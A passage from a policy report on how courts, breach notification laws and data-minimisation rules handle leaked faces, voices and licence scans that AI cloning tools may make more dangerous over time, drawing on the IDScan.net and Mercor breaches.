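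Class settlements can close off later claims even sooner, because members who don't opt out usually give up every claim arising from the breach, including claims for harm they don't yet know about. The Equifax settlement partly addressed this by accepting claims for new losses until January 2024, a little over six years after the company announced its breach. Settlements can also create conflicts between class members, as the Supreme Court recognised when it rejected a huge asbestos settlement in *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997). People who were already ill wanted generous payments at once, while people who had only been exposed needed a fund that would last. A breach class that includes both fraud victims and people whose voices might be cloned in 2035 has a similar conflict.

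### Loss of control in Europe

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to compensation for "material or non-material damage" from an infringement. The Court of Justice ruled in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that the claimant must have suffered damage, but that the damage doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

After hackers published data on more than 6 million people from Bulgaria's tax agency, one of those people sued the agency over the fear of future misuse. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that such fear can be compensable damage if the national court finds it well founded. The agency could not escape liability merely because criminals had caused the breach, and it had to prove that its security was adequate. In January 2024 the Court ruled on a case against the electronics chain MediaMarktSaturn, whose staff had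 handed one customer's documents to another and got them back within about half an hour. It held that if nobody had read the documents, the risk of misuse was hypothetical and the customer was not entitled to compensation.

Later judgments came closer to treating loss of control as damage in itself. In October 2024, after Bulgaria's company register had put a contract containing a person's details online, the Court held that even a temporary loss of control could count as damage without any further tangible consequence. In *Quirin Privatbank* (September 2025), it added that fear or annoyance caused by loss of control can also count if the claimant proves both the feeling and its cause.

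Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this approach to a leak of Facebook data in November 2024. By 2019, unknown people had run telephone numbers through the site's contact-import tool to find the matching profiles, and in 2021 data on about 533 million users appeared online. The court held that a user could claim for loss of control alone, without showing misuse or even particular anxiety, and suggested that about €100 could be appropriate. The amount depends partly on how sensitive the data is, how widely it spread, and whether the person can regain control, for example by changing a telephone number. That last factor should raise the award for a face or voice, which is much harder to change, though the court was not considering either.

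The German court also held that the user could seek a declaration that Facebook must pay for future losses from the leak, because such losses were clearly possible. This is the closest any of these courts has come to addressing a risk that grows. A final judgment of this kind can generally be relied on for 30 years, so a person who has one and is defrauded with a new tool in 2035 would not have to argue about time limits, but would still have to prove that the fraud used data from that leak.

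European claimants also face time limits. Germany allows three years from the end of the year in which the person learned of the claim. Most of the affected Facebook users could have learned of the leak in April 2021, so they had until the end of 2024, about six weeks after the judgment. In December 2024, a federation of consumer organisations filed a collective action to suspend the time limit for people who joined it. About 6 million of the accounts were German, and €100 for each would total €600 million, so the American worry about mass claims also applies to the European approach.

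### The suits against Mercor and IDScan.net

The latest reports on both sets of cases describe complaints but no ruling on standing yet. The first Mercor plaintiffs accuse the company of negligence, unjust enrichment, breach of an implied contract and invasion of privacy, according to HR Dive. Most of the injuries they describe would not be enough on their own under *Holmes*. Lisa Gill alleges lost time and a higher risk of identity theft, according to ComplianceHub, while another contractor, NaTivia Esson, expects to spend time and money protecting herself. Most of the cases are in northern California, in the Ninth Circuit, where plaintiffs with leaked face data have a better argument under *Patel*.

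Two other cases include claims that don't depend on criminals misusing the data later. In Texas, Heidi White and Kristen Beltran allege that Mercor's monitoring software captured private material from contractors' screens and that Mercor passed it to AI companies. The plaintiffs in *Ananthula* invoke the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to Hausfeld, partly because Mercor allegedly built profiles of applicants that they could not see or correct. The act allows fixed damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so the plaintiffs would not have to put a value on a risk. But *Spokeo* and *TransUnion* both required a concrete injury for claims under that act, so a federal judge will still ask for one.

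eSecurity Planet's *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Driver's License Breach* (2026) reports that plaintiffs from California, Florida, Georgia and Louisiana are suing IDScan.net, saying that businesses they used had scanned their licences with its technology. Frigo's *The IDScan data breach* (2026) counts nine class actions filed between 2 and 4 September. Muncaster reports that the plaintiffs want damages and better security. Louisiana is in the Fifth Circuit, which has remarked that it knows of no tort that makes a person liable for wasting someone else's time, though it left open whether lost time can support standing.

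Under the reasoning in *Holmes*, which doesn't bind Louisiana judges, a plaintiff whose licence was listed on Nexus would have standing to seek damages. Proving that the licence was listed is harder, because the site closed the day Krebs published his story and most people never got to search it. Plaintiffs may have to rely on Krebs's findings, the company's records or whatever the FBI recovers. IDScan.net acknowledges in its *Notification of Data Security Incident* that the files could include names, birth dates and identity document numbers, which helps plaintiffs a little.

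Many Mercor contractors may never have their cases heard in court. ClaimsHero, a law firm recruiting claimants, reports that Mercor's agreement with its workers sends disputes to private arbitration. The firm plans to bring many individual arbitration cases instead of a class action. It lists deepfake impersonation among the risks, but this is a lawyer's argument for clients, not a finding. Arbitrators don't have to apply the federal rules on standing, so one could award damages for the risk of a cloned voice before any judge does. But arbitration is usually confidential, and an award would not bind any court.

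## What do breach notification laws miss when harm grows later?

People can sue over a breach or take precautions only once they know about it, and most learn of it from the organisation that lost their data. A breach notification law requires breached organisations to tell regulators, affected people or both. California's took effect in 2003, and every American state had one by 2018, as Kesari notes in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*. The GDPR has required notification across the European Union since 2018.

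American legislators wrote breach notification laws with identity theft in mind, where a thief steals a card number or a Social Security number and soon uses it. Hawaii's legislators wrote that their law would "alleviate the growing plague of identity theft". A victim who hears in time can cancel the card or block new loans. A voice recording that becomes useful to criminals five years after it leaked doesn't fit that pattern.

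### Which leaks require a notice

The GDPR sets two thresholds for notification. Under Article 33, an organisation must report a breach to its national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Under Article 34, it must also tell the affected people if a high risk to them is likely, and describe the probable consequences. It doesn't have to tell them if the stolen data was properly encrypted, or if it has since removed the high risk. It must keep a record of every breach, whatever the risk. These rules cover any personal data, so photographs and voice recordings count even though the law doesn't list them.

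American state laws usually require notice of a breach only if it exposes someone's name together with a listed item, such as a Social Security number, driving licence number or bank account number. The law of the state where the victim lives applies, so a national company may have to follow fifty different laws. According to Kesari, most states excuse an organisation from giving notice if it reasonably concludes that harm is unlikely. New Jersey requires the organisation to put that conclusion in writing and keep it for five years. Many laws require notice only "without unreasonable delay", while others set a deadline, such as 45 days in Vermont and 60 in Louisiana. California introduced a 30-day limit in January 2026.

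The lists differ most on faces and voices. Applied to a file that also gives the person's name, the wording of five laws works out as follows:

| Law | Face photo | Voice recording | Scan of a driving licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| California | Only if someone used or stored it for facial recognition | Not listed | Covered, because it shows the licence number |
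| New York | Not listed, but measurements of the face are | Not listed, but a voiceprint is | Covered, because of the number |
| Louisiana | Not listed, but measurements used to log someone in are | Not listed, but a voiceprint used to log someone in is | Covered, because of the number |
| Massachusetts | Not listed | Not listed | Covered, because of the number |

A voiceprint is a set of measurements that identifies a speaker, much like the speaker embedding in a cloning system. In New York, a company that loses voiceprints must tell its customers, but a company that loses recordings may not have to, even though anyone can compute a voiceprint from a recording. New York's law also covers other digital representations of biometric data, so the state's attorney general might argue that a recording counts. Recordings are more useful to an impersonator because a cloning system can work from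 them directly. A recruitment firm that lost only recorded job interviews labelled with the applicants' names would probably not have to notify anyone in much of the United States.

Most breaches expose several kinds of data, so victims often get a notice because something else in the file is covered by the law. But a law's list of covered data also affects what the notice must contain. California, for example, requires the notice to list the types of "personal information" involved, and the law defines that term by a list that doesn't include ordinary photographs, so an organisation can leave them out and still comply.

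### IDScan.net's two notices

IDScan.net posted its first notice on its website on 4 September 2026, three days after Krebs reported that the Nexus site was selling scans of driving licences. Smalley (2026) reports in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* that the company said full names and the numbers of driving licences or other government identity documents might be affected. The notice page carried an instruction for search engines not to index it, so a victim who searched the web for news of the breach was unlikely to find it.

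The company filed a second notice with the Illinois attorney general on 17 September. Whittaker reports that it added birth dates and passport numbers to the types of data affected, and said that IDScan.net could not determine how many people in Illinois were affected.

Neither list included the photograph on the card, or the home address printed on most licences. But Krebs's record on Nexus contained six images of his licence, and people could buy such images until the site closed on 1 September. Someone who read only the notices would think thieves had a licence number, which a state can replace.

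A first notice is often incomplete, and IDScan.net said its investigation was continuing. That excuse is weaker for the second notice, which came more than two weeks after Krebs publicly described the images. The omission may still be lawful in most states, because their laws require notice when the number alone is exposed but do not list the photograph.

The September 4 notice also mentioned, apparently as a reassurance, that the thieves charged for full access. That is poor reassurance, because criminals usually get stolen data by paying for it.

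The notices were even less useful because IDScan.net was a supplier. Most state laws require a company that holds data for another business to alert that business, which must then tell the people affected. A traveller who handed a licence to a car rental clerk would recognise the rental firm's name but has probably never heard of IDScan.net.

### One assessment of one incident

Even a perfect notice in September 2026 would have described only the risk at that time. The breached organisation assesses its own incident soon after discovering it, usually only once. It also has a reason to conclude that harm is unlikely, because a notice brings bad publicity and lawsuits.

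Even an honest organisation can misjudge the risk of a breach if it looks at that incident alone. Where an identity check is strict, leaking one item adds far more risk if the matching item has already leaked. A typical American harm test doesn't require the organisation to find out whether it has.

European practice comes closer to accounting for harm that grows later. In their guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities tell organisations to consider how easily someone could match the leaked data with other information. They also recognise that risk can change. If thieves steal encrypted data, the organisation may not have to notify anyone at first. If the key later leaks, or someone finds a flaw in the encryption, it must reassess the risk and may then have to notify people.

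A new cloning tool has much the same effect as a broken cipher because it makes data that a thief already holds usable without another theft. The same reasoning could therefore require a first notice years after the theft, but it would not require a second. An organisation that notified its customers in 2019 has met its legal duty, even if new tools make their leaked recordings easier to misuse in 2026. AT&T, for example, planned no second notice when its customers' records reappeared in 2025. Alabama lets companies send its attorney general updated information about a breach, but it does not require them to report that old data has become more dangerous.

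### The European plan to report fewer breaches

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* explains that organisations would have to report a breach to the authority only if it was likely to cause a high risk, which is already the threshold for telling the people affected. They would have 96 hours to report it instead of 72. The EU's data protection authorities supported both changes in February 2026, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

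The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It keeps the 96-hour deadline and revises which breaches organisations must report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). None of this is law yet, and the old rules still applied in early November. Talks can start only once the European Parliament has settled its own position, which it had not done by 22 October (The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026).

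The extra day matters little for harm that appears years later. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) also expects it to make almost no practical difference for most companies, because first reports are necessarily vague and the details follow later.

The higher threshold matters more. Under a compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) drew up in May, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national authorities, would publish a common list of circumstances that make a high risk likely and another of circumstances that don't. It would review the list at least every three years to take account of new security threats. Organisations would still have to assess each breach and document the ones they didn't report.

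The review would let the rules be updated for new tools, but only for breaches that happen afterwards. Suppose the Board classed short voice recordings as low-risk in 2027 and changed its mind in 2030. Organisations that lost recordings in between would have told nobody. Under Article 34, an authority could order them to inform people once the old data became dangerous, but it would first have to know about the breaches. It could ask to see an organisation's internal records to find them, if it knew which organisation to ask and that organisation still existed.

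Supporters of exempting lower-risk breaches from reporting can fairly say that authorities now receive many trivial reports and could spend the time on serious cases instead. A short report for these breaches, giving only the date, the types of data and the number of people affected, would save much of that time and still leave the authority with a list of them.

### What the laws have achieved so far

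In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared changes in identity theft between states with and without a law, as states adopted their laws at different times. They used each state's identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, grouped into half-years, for a total of 800 observations. Adoption reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 5.7% on average, or about 6% in the version published in a journal in 2011.

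The estimate depends on complaints, and a notice may prompt people to complain about thefts they would otherwise have missed, which would hide part of any benefit. The researchers also describe the estimate as the effect on theft caused by breaches, although 56% of victims in one survey they cite did not know how the thief had got their details.

Kesari studied which parts of the laws work, using about twenty years of the same agency's figures and a method called synthetic control. For each state that adopted a provision, the method takes a weighted average of identity theft rates in states without it, with weights chosen so that the average matches the adopting state's rate before adoption. The estimated effect is the difference between the two after adoption.

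| Provision | Change in reported identity theft | Change per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Any notification law | −5.6% | −4.5 |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% | −10.7 |
| Notice to credit reference agencies | −7.7% | −10.4 |
| Fixed deadline | −9.3% | −7.9 |
| Right for victims to sue under the law | −3.4% | −3.7 |
| Notice when encrypted data is stolen with its key | −11.5% | −15.7 |
| No exception for low-risk breaches | +4.9% | +5.2 |

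Most surprisingly, the last row shows that reported identity theft rose where organisations had to notify people even about breaches they considered harmless. This may be because people who get too many warnings ignore the important ones, or because extra notices lead people to discover and report more theft. Kesari doubts the second explanation because the basic laws did not raise reports. But those laws could have increased reporting while preventing enough theft to offset the increase, so this explanation is still possible.

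The other estimates also call for caution. The artificial twins for fixed deadlines matched the real states' past rates much less closely than the twins for the other provisions did. A national company that improves its security because of one state's law protects people in every state, so comparing states understates the law's effect. States that require notice to a regulator may also have more active regulators, so a state that copied the rule without an equally active regulator might gain less.

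Legislators also hoped that bad publicity would push companies to protect data better. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this on the hardware chain Home Depot, from which thieves took 56 million payment card numbers in 2014. They used debit card sales processed by one large bank at 302 stores, covering 20 weeks around the announcement of the breach. They reasoned that angry customers could easily punish a store if its main competitor, Lowe's, had a branch within three miles, so they compared the 188 stores with a Lowe's that close to the other 114.

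Sales and visits did not diverge between the two groups. The margin of error for sales is wide enough to hide a fall of more than 10%, but the figure for visits rules out a fall of more than about 5%. The comparison also can't detect customers who avoided all Home Depot stores, because they would reduce sales in both groups alike. Home Depot lost card numbers, which banks replace, and customers might react more strongly to a leak of their facial data.

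Even so, the result is discouraging for breaches like IDScan.net's. Unlike Home Depot's customers, who knew where they had shopped and could go elsewhere, the people whose licences IDScan.net held had not chosen the company and could not leave it.

All these studies measure reported identity theft or sales during periods when leaked data was mostly text. None measures whether a notice prevents fraud that becomes possible only years later, but they are still the best guide to which reforms might work.

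### Listing photographs and recordings

The simplest reform is to add face photographs, voice recordings and document scans to the state lists, and to require the notice to explain how each could be misused. IDScan.net would then have had to tell people that thieves might have pictures of both sides of their licence and could use them to open an account online.

The largest effect in Kesari's table gives this idea some support. Many early laws exempted encrypted data without saying what should happen if the thief also took the key. Reported theft fell by about 11% in states that closed this gap, which meant judging a leak by what the thief could do with the data. Treating a recording as equivalent to the voiceprint that anyone can compute from it applies the same principle.

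A carelessly drafted duty to notify people about leaked images and recordings would cover every team photograph on a stolen laptop, and would probably lead to the notices about harmless breaches that Kesari warns about in the last row. Legislators could limit the duty to images and recordings that the file linked to a name and that people had not made public themselves. Even then, businesses that record all their customer calls would send many more notices than they do now.

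### Counting earlier leaks

The law could also require organisations to judge the risk of a leak in combination with earlier ones. They would not need to research each victim. A regulator could tell American companies to assume that thieves already have everyone's name, address, birth date and Social Security number, and to ask what the new leak adds. A photograph or a voice recording would then clearly matter.

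The same assumption would let a company that lost only Social Security numbers argue that thieves already had them and that its breach did no harm. That may be close to true on average, but the people whose numbers had not leaked before need the warning most, and the company can't tell who they are. The law would therefore have to count earlier leaks only when they increase the risk, and keep the automatic notice for Social Security numbers.

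Assessing each breach together with data that has already leaked could also go too far. If thieves already have most of a profile, almost any new item helps complete it, and the exception for low-risk breaches would hardly ever apply. The evidence favours using this combined assessment to decide what to report to a regulator, and keeping a higher threshold for sending letters to the public.

### A second notice when the risk changes

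A third option is to warn people again when their old data becomes more dangerous. This addresses later harm directly, but warning them by post would probably cost more than it saves. In the earlier invented breach of ten million people, $40 million of harm was still to come when the new tool appeared. At an assumed dollar per letter, writing to everyone would cost $10 million, so the letters would have to prevent a quarter of the remaining harm to break even. The effects in Kesari's table are mostly between 3% and 11%, and preventing 10% would save $4 million. The comparison is rough because his percentages describe all reported identity theft in a state, not the harm from one breach, but the gap is large.

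Email would be far cheaper, though it would add to the hundreds of millions of notices that American organisations already send each year. Critics of the laws worried about the number of notices long before generative models. The law professor Fred Cate, whom Romanosky and colleagues quote, argued that if breaches cause real harm then "notices are too little", and that if they don't, notices are a needless expense. He also warned that people would stop paying attention to them. The first criticism applies especially to a second notice about a face or voice, because the reader can't change either.

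Some companies may no longer exist by the time a second notice is needed. National Public Data filed for bankruptcy in October 2024, a few months after its stolen records appeared online for free, and later closed. Companies that survive may have lost touch with former customers, and requiring them to keep contact details for decades would create more data that could be stolen.

When licence scans leak, the state agency that issued the licence is a better sender for the notice, because it usually has the holder's current address and can replace the card and give it a new number. It can't replace the holder's face, but it could tell banks that the old number should no longer pass a check.

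There is also better evidence for notifying institutions than for sending the public repeated letters. In Kesari's estimates, requiring notice to regulators or credit reference agencies did more than the basic duty to tell the people affected. A regulator that learned of a new danger could warn the banks and telephone companies that rely on voice or document checks, and reserve individual letters for people in unusual danger, such as those in hiding.

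### A register that outlasts the breached company

All of this depends on someone knowing which data leaked and when. Kesari counted only six states whose regulators published breach notices online: California, Washington, Oregon, New Hampshire, Vermont and Montana. The European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, but the member states prefer one in each country, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. National entry points could feed a common register if they recorded the same facts in the same format.

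Have I Been Pwned, a private service run by the Australian security researcher Troy Hunt, already does part of the job. It collects leaked files, lets people check whether their email address is in them, and emails subscribers when their address turns up in a newly added leak, including an old breach that has only just surfaced. This works because most stolen customer databases contain email addresses. A driving licence doesn't show one, so a file of licence scans alone could not be searched this way.

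An official register could list breaches instead of people, because a register of victims would be another target for thieves, who would learn little from a list of incidents. Each entry would give the organisation, the dates, the types of data and the businesses it served. A traveller could see that a company had lost scans from a rental desk in a given month, even if the company had since closed. Researchers could also use the register to look for a rise in fraud among people whose faces and numbers had leaked separately.

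Someone would still have to decide when the risk had changed enough to justify a warning. The breached company has an interest in saying that it hasn't, and legislatures are slow, so a data protection authority or a state attorney general is a more natural choice. Neither can tell from the launch of a new cloning tool whether it defeats real checks. They would need banks to report how often forged faces, voices and documents get through. Banks may be reluctant because the figures are embarrassing and because a public warning that old recordings now pass a bank's voice check would also help criminals. A regulator could warn the institutions first and the public after a fixed delay, like the six months that the bank in Wang and colleagues' test asked for.

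## Should organisations collect and keep less personal data?

Data minimization means collecting only the data a purpose needs and keeping it only as long as it is needed. Breach notices and lawsuits deal with data that has already leaked, but minimization reduces what a breach can expose, because thieves can't copy a recording that was never made or has been deleted. Old records can make up most of what thieves take. When hackers broke into the Australian lender Latitude in March 2023, they took about 7.9 million driving licence numbers, roughly 60% of which customers had supplied more than ten years earlier.

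### What the law already requires

| Law | What an organisation may collect | How long it may keep the data |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 5 | What it needs for a stated purpose | As long as that purpose requires |
| California | What is reasonably necessary and proportionate for the purpose it disclosed, or a compatible one | As long as reasonably necessary for that purpose; it must tell people the period or how it decides |
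| Maryland | What is reasonably necessary and proportionate for the product the customer asked for; sensitive data only if strictly necessary | As long as a disclosed or compatible purpose covers it; sensitive data only while strictly necessary |

Even without a breach, European regulators can order an organisation to delete data and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In 2019 Denmark's regulator recommended a fine of 1.2 million kroner (about €160,000) for the taxi company Taxa 4x35, which deleted customers' names after two years but kept their telephone numbers for five because its database relied on them. The same year, Berlin's regulator fined the landlord Deutsche Wohnen €14.5 million over an archive of tenants' financial documents that had no way to delete them. German courts were still dealing with that case more than four years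 later.

California's privacy agency and attorney general can each seek $2,500 per violation of the state's privacy law, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional or involved children, before adjustments for inflation. In 2025 Honda agreed to pay $632,500, partly for demanding more personal details than it needed from people who wanted to stop it selling their data. Californians can also claim $100 to $750 each after some breaches caused by poor security, so a company that keeps licence numbers it doesn't need might owe more after a breach.

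Most state laws limit data collection according to the purposes a business discloses, as JD Supra's *Maryland’s New Approach to Data Minimization Creates Unique Compliance Issues* explains, so a business can collect more by writing a broader privacy notice. Maryland instead considers whether the data is necessary for the product. Under its law, even a customer's consent doesn't excuse unnecessary collection of sensitive data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance*. The law took effect in October 2025 but doesn't apply to anything a company did with data before April 2026, according to CCIA's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act Summary* (2024).

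Maryland's attorney general can seek up to $10,000 per violation of the state's new privacy law, or $25,000 for repeated violations, and until April 2027 may first give a business the chance to fix the problem, according to DataGrail's *Why Maryland's New Privacy Law Could Be the Strictest in the US*. In August 2026, civil rights and privacy groups accused seven companies of breaking the law, according to CBS News' *Coalition alleges companies are violating Maryland's new data privacy law* (2026). *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that the groups say data brokers sold data to police and federal immigration agencies.

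The strict rule still doesn't cover much of the data an impersonator wants. Maryland's definition of biometric data leaves out ordinary photographs and recordings, so a licence scan or a recorded phone call usually falls under the looser general rule. Maryland's *Senate Bill 541* also exempts data about job applicants, employees and contractors that an organisation uses in that context, so recorded job interviews like Mercor's would fall outside the law. California's law does cover applicants and contractors.

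The United States has no general federal law requiring organisations to minimise the personal data they collect and keep, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2024 it accused Blackbaud, which makes software for charities and schools, of keeping former clients' data for years after it needed it, and treated this as unfair in itself. Blackbaud had to delete the data it didn't need and publish a schedule for deleting the rest. Such orders typically last 20 years, and a company that breaks one can face large fines. But the FTC acted only after a hacker stole Blackbaud's files in 2020, so its order came too late to protect the people whose data was in them.

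### The argument from unknown future risk

Peter Fernando and Louisa Joblin, lawyers in New Zealand, argue that generative AI strengthens the case for deletion. Fernando and Joblin describe a hacker who steals a photo ID and makes a video of its owner holding it up to the camera. Their article is advice to clients and measures nothing, but it points to a more general argument:

1. Some data, such as a face or a birth date, describes a person for decades.
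2. Tools that appear after a leak can make such data more useful to criminals.
3. Nobody can predict those tools, so an organisation can't know what a leak of its data would eventually cost.
4. Nobody can undo a leak, but an organisation that deletes data can usually ask for it again.

If all four are true, organisations should delete permanent data sooner than today's fraud figures suggest.

The first premise holds for birth dates and fairly well for faces and voices, although these change with age, so a photograph of a ten-year-old will be of little use to someone impersonating the adult. Progress in voice cloning supports the second premise, though there is much less evidence that criminals have used leaked data this way. The danger can also fall. If banks stopped accepting pictures of driving licences, old scans would be much less useful to thieves.

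The third premise supports deletion only if the bad surprises are larger than the good ones. If the true harm were equally likely to be above or below the forecast by the same amount, the uncertainty would cancel out. Larger bad surprises are plausible because misuse can't fall below zero but can multiply, as it did in the earlier hypothetical breach of ten million people.

An organisation that can't predict a tool can still put rough odds on one. The expected cost of keeping one person's record for another year is

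cost of one more year = *b* × [(1 − *u*) × *H* + *u* × *H*′]

Here *b* is the chance of a breach that year, *u* is the chance that a new tool later makes the data more dangerous, *H* is the harm per person without the tool, and *H*′ is the harm with it. In the invented breach, *H* was about $8 over ten years and *H*′ was $21. If *b* is 2%, keeping the data for another year adds 16 cents of expected harm per person when *u* is zero and 29 cents when *u* is 50%. If a person's record is worth 20 cents a year to the business, deleting it makes sense once *u* exceeds about 15%.

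When a company leaks personal data, most of the harm falls on the people whose data it held and on anyone who gets defrauded. Even a company that agrees it should collect and keep less data therefore has only a weak financial reason to do so, which is why legal rules and default settings matter.

Deleting data when a dangerous tool appears protects people only if nobody has already copied it. This weakens one possible reply to the fourth premise, that a company keeps its options open by holding data because it can always delete it later, whereas deletion today is final. By its own account, IDScan.net learned of its intruder about five months after the break-in. Deleting the scans that day would not have protected anyone whose licence the thieves already had. Because a company can't react in time once its data has leaked, the calculation has to include harm from later tools.

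The argument for deleting personal data is strongest for documents that customers carry around and can show again. A car rental firm can ask a returning customer for their licence again, but a hospital can't retake last year's X-ray. If the argument ignored this difference, it would justify deleting everything, since almost any record might become dangerous some day.

### Identity checks that build new stores

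Businesses scan identity documents to stop fraud or to keep children out, and many then keep the scans. By default, new IDScan.net accounts collect everything and delete nothing, according to the company's help page, *How can I control what visitor data is collected and retained?*. Krebs (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* that clients on the cheapest plan couldn't change this default. The help page lists automatic deletion for every plan, after eight hours to a year, so either the company has changed its terms or one of the two sources is wrong.

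The same software automatically deletes images of US military identity cards because federal law restricts copying them, so the company already knows how to delete images by default.

Craig Keefner, an analyst at The Industry Group, which tracks companies that sell scanning equipment, blames an industry-wide habit of treating a scan as "a record to be archived". Krebs reports that The Industry Group looked at 26 vendors in September 2026 and found that ten published nothing about how long they keep images. Published policies vary widely. SheerID's *Data retention and privacy settings* gives a standard period of seven days after review for documents people upload to prove they are students or soldiers. Entrust keeps images of faces and identity documents for up to a year, unless its client chooses a shorter period. By default, Plaid keeps identity-check data for as long as the client remains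 a customer.

A shorter period helps less than it seems to if an intruder stays a long time. Suppose clients scan *F* licences a month, the vendor keeps each scan for *R* months, and the intruder copies everything for *D* months. The thief gets at most

*F* × (*R* + *D*) scans

IDScan.net advertised about 21 million checks a month. With the five-month intrusion it reported, the upper limits are:

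| How long the vendor keeps scans | Already stored when the intruder arrives | Added during five months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 252 million | 105 million | 357 million |
| 30 days | 21 million | 105 million | 126 million |
| Eight hours | 0.2 million | 105 million | About 105 million |
| Not at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real numbers would be lower, because some clients store nothing and the thieves may not have copied everything. But the copying seems to have been continuous, since the licence count on Nexus, the site that sold the scans, rose by nearly 400,000 in the day before KrebsOnSecurity published its story. Cutting storage from a year to 30 days removes almost two-thirds of the total, and cutting it further to eight hours removes only another 21 million. Storing nothing removes far more, although an intruder with deep enough access could still copy scans as they arrive.

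A 30-day limit would have protected Krebs's own licence if the company's dates are right, since they put the intrusion about nine months after the June 2025 scan. If the sellers' dates are right, the sellers may have taken the scan within days, and the limit might not have helped.

Clients may not know what their vendor keeps. Caesars Entertainment told KrebsOnSecurity that it had stopped using IDScan.net's software in February 2025 and had not authorised the vendor to retain data from its accounts. IDScan.net told Caesars that the breach should not affect it, and no evidence has emerged to the contrary. But a former client usually can't inspect the vendor's storage, so it has to rely on such assurances.

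### Age checks

At least 27 American states require age checks for online adult content, but Krebs reports Keefner's view that these laws do little to stop vendors from keeping the images they collect. Illinois makes cannabis dispensaries scan every customer's identity document but doesn't limit how long they can keep the image. Texas requires companies to destroy biometric identifiers within a year, but this covers measurements such as face geometry, not photographs of licences. Arizona forbids adult websites from keeping material from age checks, but the ban wouldn't apply to a shop that scans identity documents.

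AU10TIX, a company that checks identities for large online platforms, left login credentials exposed on the internet for more than a year. In 2024 a researcher used them to reach a logging system that linked to users' names, birth dates and images of their identity documents. EFF, an American digital rights group that opposes mandatory age checks, acknowledged that nobody apart from the researcher was known to have seen the data. The images could be reached through a log that engineers used to monitor the system, so a company that deletes scans from its main database also has to clear its logs and backups.

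In 2025 attackers breached a customer service contractor for the chat platform Discord. Techdirt's *Another Day, Another Age Verification Data Breach* (2025) reports that the exposed data included official photo IDs from people who had appealed against a decision about their age. Discord put the number at about 70,000. Any automatic age check makes mistakes, and the people it wrongly rejects need a way to appeal, which often means sending a document to a person. Even if a company designs its main check to keep no data, documents can still build up in its appeals queue.

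EFF predicted that people might soon have uploaded their identity documents to half a dozen platforms. If each holder has an independent 2% chance of a breach every year, the chance that at least one of six leaks the document within ten years is

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70%

With one holder it is 18%. The 2% is invented, and real breaches are not independent, since several platforms may use the same vendor. But the number of copies clearly matters. Requiring holders to delete each document after the check would greatly reduce the figure and still allow age checks.

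### Checking without keeping

The simplest alternative is to check the document, record the answer and delete the image. A bar needs to know that a customer was over 21, not the customer's address. If it wants to recognise returning visitors, it can store a hash of the licence number, which is a code calculated from the number that can't be directly reversed. IDScan.net offers hashing but leaves it off by default. A plain hash gives limited protection, because a thief's computer can try every possible eight-digit number in seconds. The vendor should therefore mix in a secret key that it stores elsewhere.

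Another option is to process the data on the customer's phone. An app can estimate someone's age from a selfie and send the website only a yes or no on whether they are old enough. But the website has to trust software on a device that the user controls, and a determined teenager may find a modified app that always sends a yes. Estimates are also least reliable for people near the age limit, so websites would still need documents and appeals for them.

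Digital credentials let a website check a visitor's age without guessing it or seeing a birth date. An issuer, usually a government agency, lists facts about the holder on separate lines, such as the birth date, the address and "over 18: yes". It adds a long random number to each line, hashes each one and signs the list of hashes. The holder's phone stores all of this. To enter a website, the phone sends the signed list, the line "over 18: yes" and that line's random number. The website recomputes that line's hash, finds it in the list and checks the signature. The random numbers prevent the website from working out the other facts from their hashes. Without them, it could hash all of the about 36,500 birth dates in a century and see which one matched.

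Two websites could still compare their signed lists and discover that the same person had visited both. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this. It is a calculation that lets the phone prove to the website that it holds a validly signed credential for someone over 18, without revealing the signature or the list.

The European Union has an age-check app based on such proofs. Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, objects that people still have to prove their identity to set it up, which gives hackers a target at that step. How serious this is depends on who does the identity check. If a private company collects passports for it and keeps them, the app has only changed where the data is stored. If the agency that issued the passport does the check, it already holds the photograph and birth date, so the app needn't create another copy.

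A 2024 EU regulation goes further. By late December 2026, every member state must offer a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds such credentials for many purposes. Banks and many other large businesses must accept the wallet about a year later. Germany announced in 2025 that its own would launch in January 2027. Using a wallet is voluntary, and businesses must register the data they intend to ask for, which should discourage excessive requests. It is too early to know how many people will use the wallets or whether businesses will stop asking for scans.

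A proof of age doesn't show who is holding the phone, so a teenager can use a parent's phone to pass the check. It is also not enough for a car rental firm, which needs the driver's name in case the car isn't returned. Credentials can limit what the firm receives to a name, a licence number and confirmation that the licence is valid, so the firm has no photograph that could be stolen.

### Reasons to keep records

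Some organisations must keep identity data by law. The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation, which takes effect in July 2027, requires banks to keep unredacted copies of the documents they used to check a customer until five years after the relationship ends. Banks must then delete the copies, unless an authority orders them to keep the copies for up to five more years in a particular case. Someone who opens an account in 2027 and closes it in 2047 would have a passport scan on file until 2052. Banks may keep a reference instead of a copy if they can produce the information at once, but then somebody else has to hold the information.

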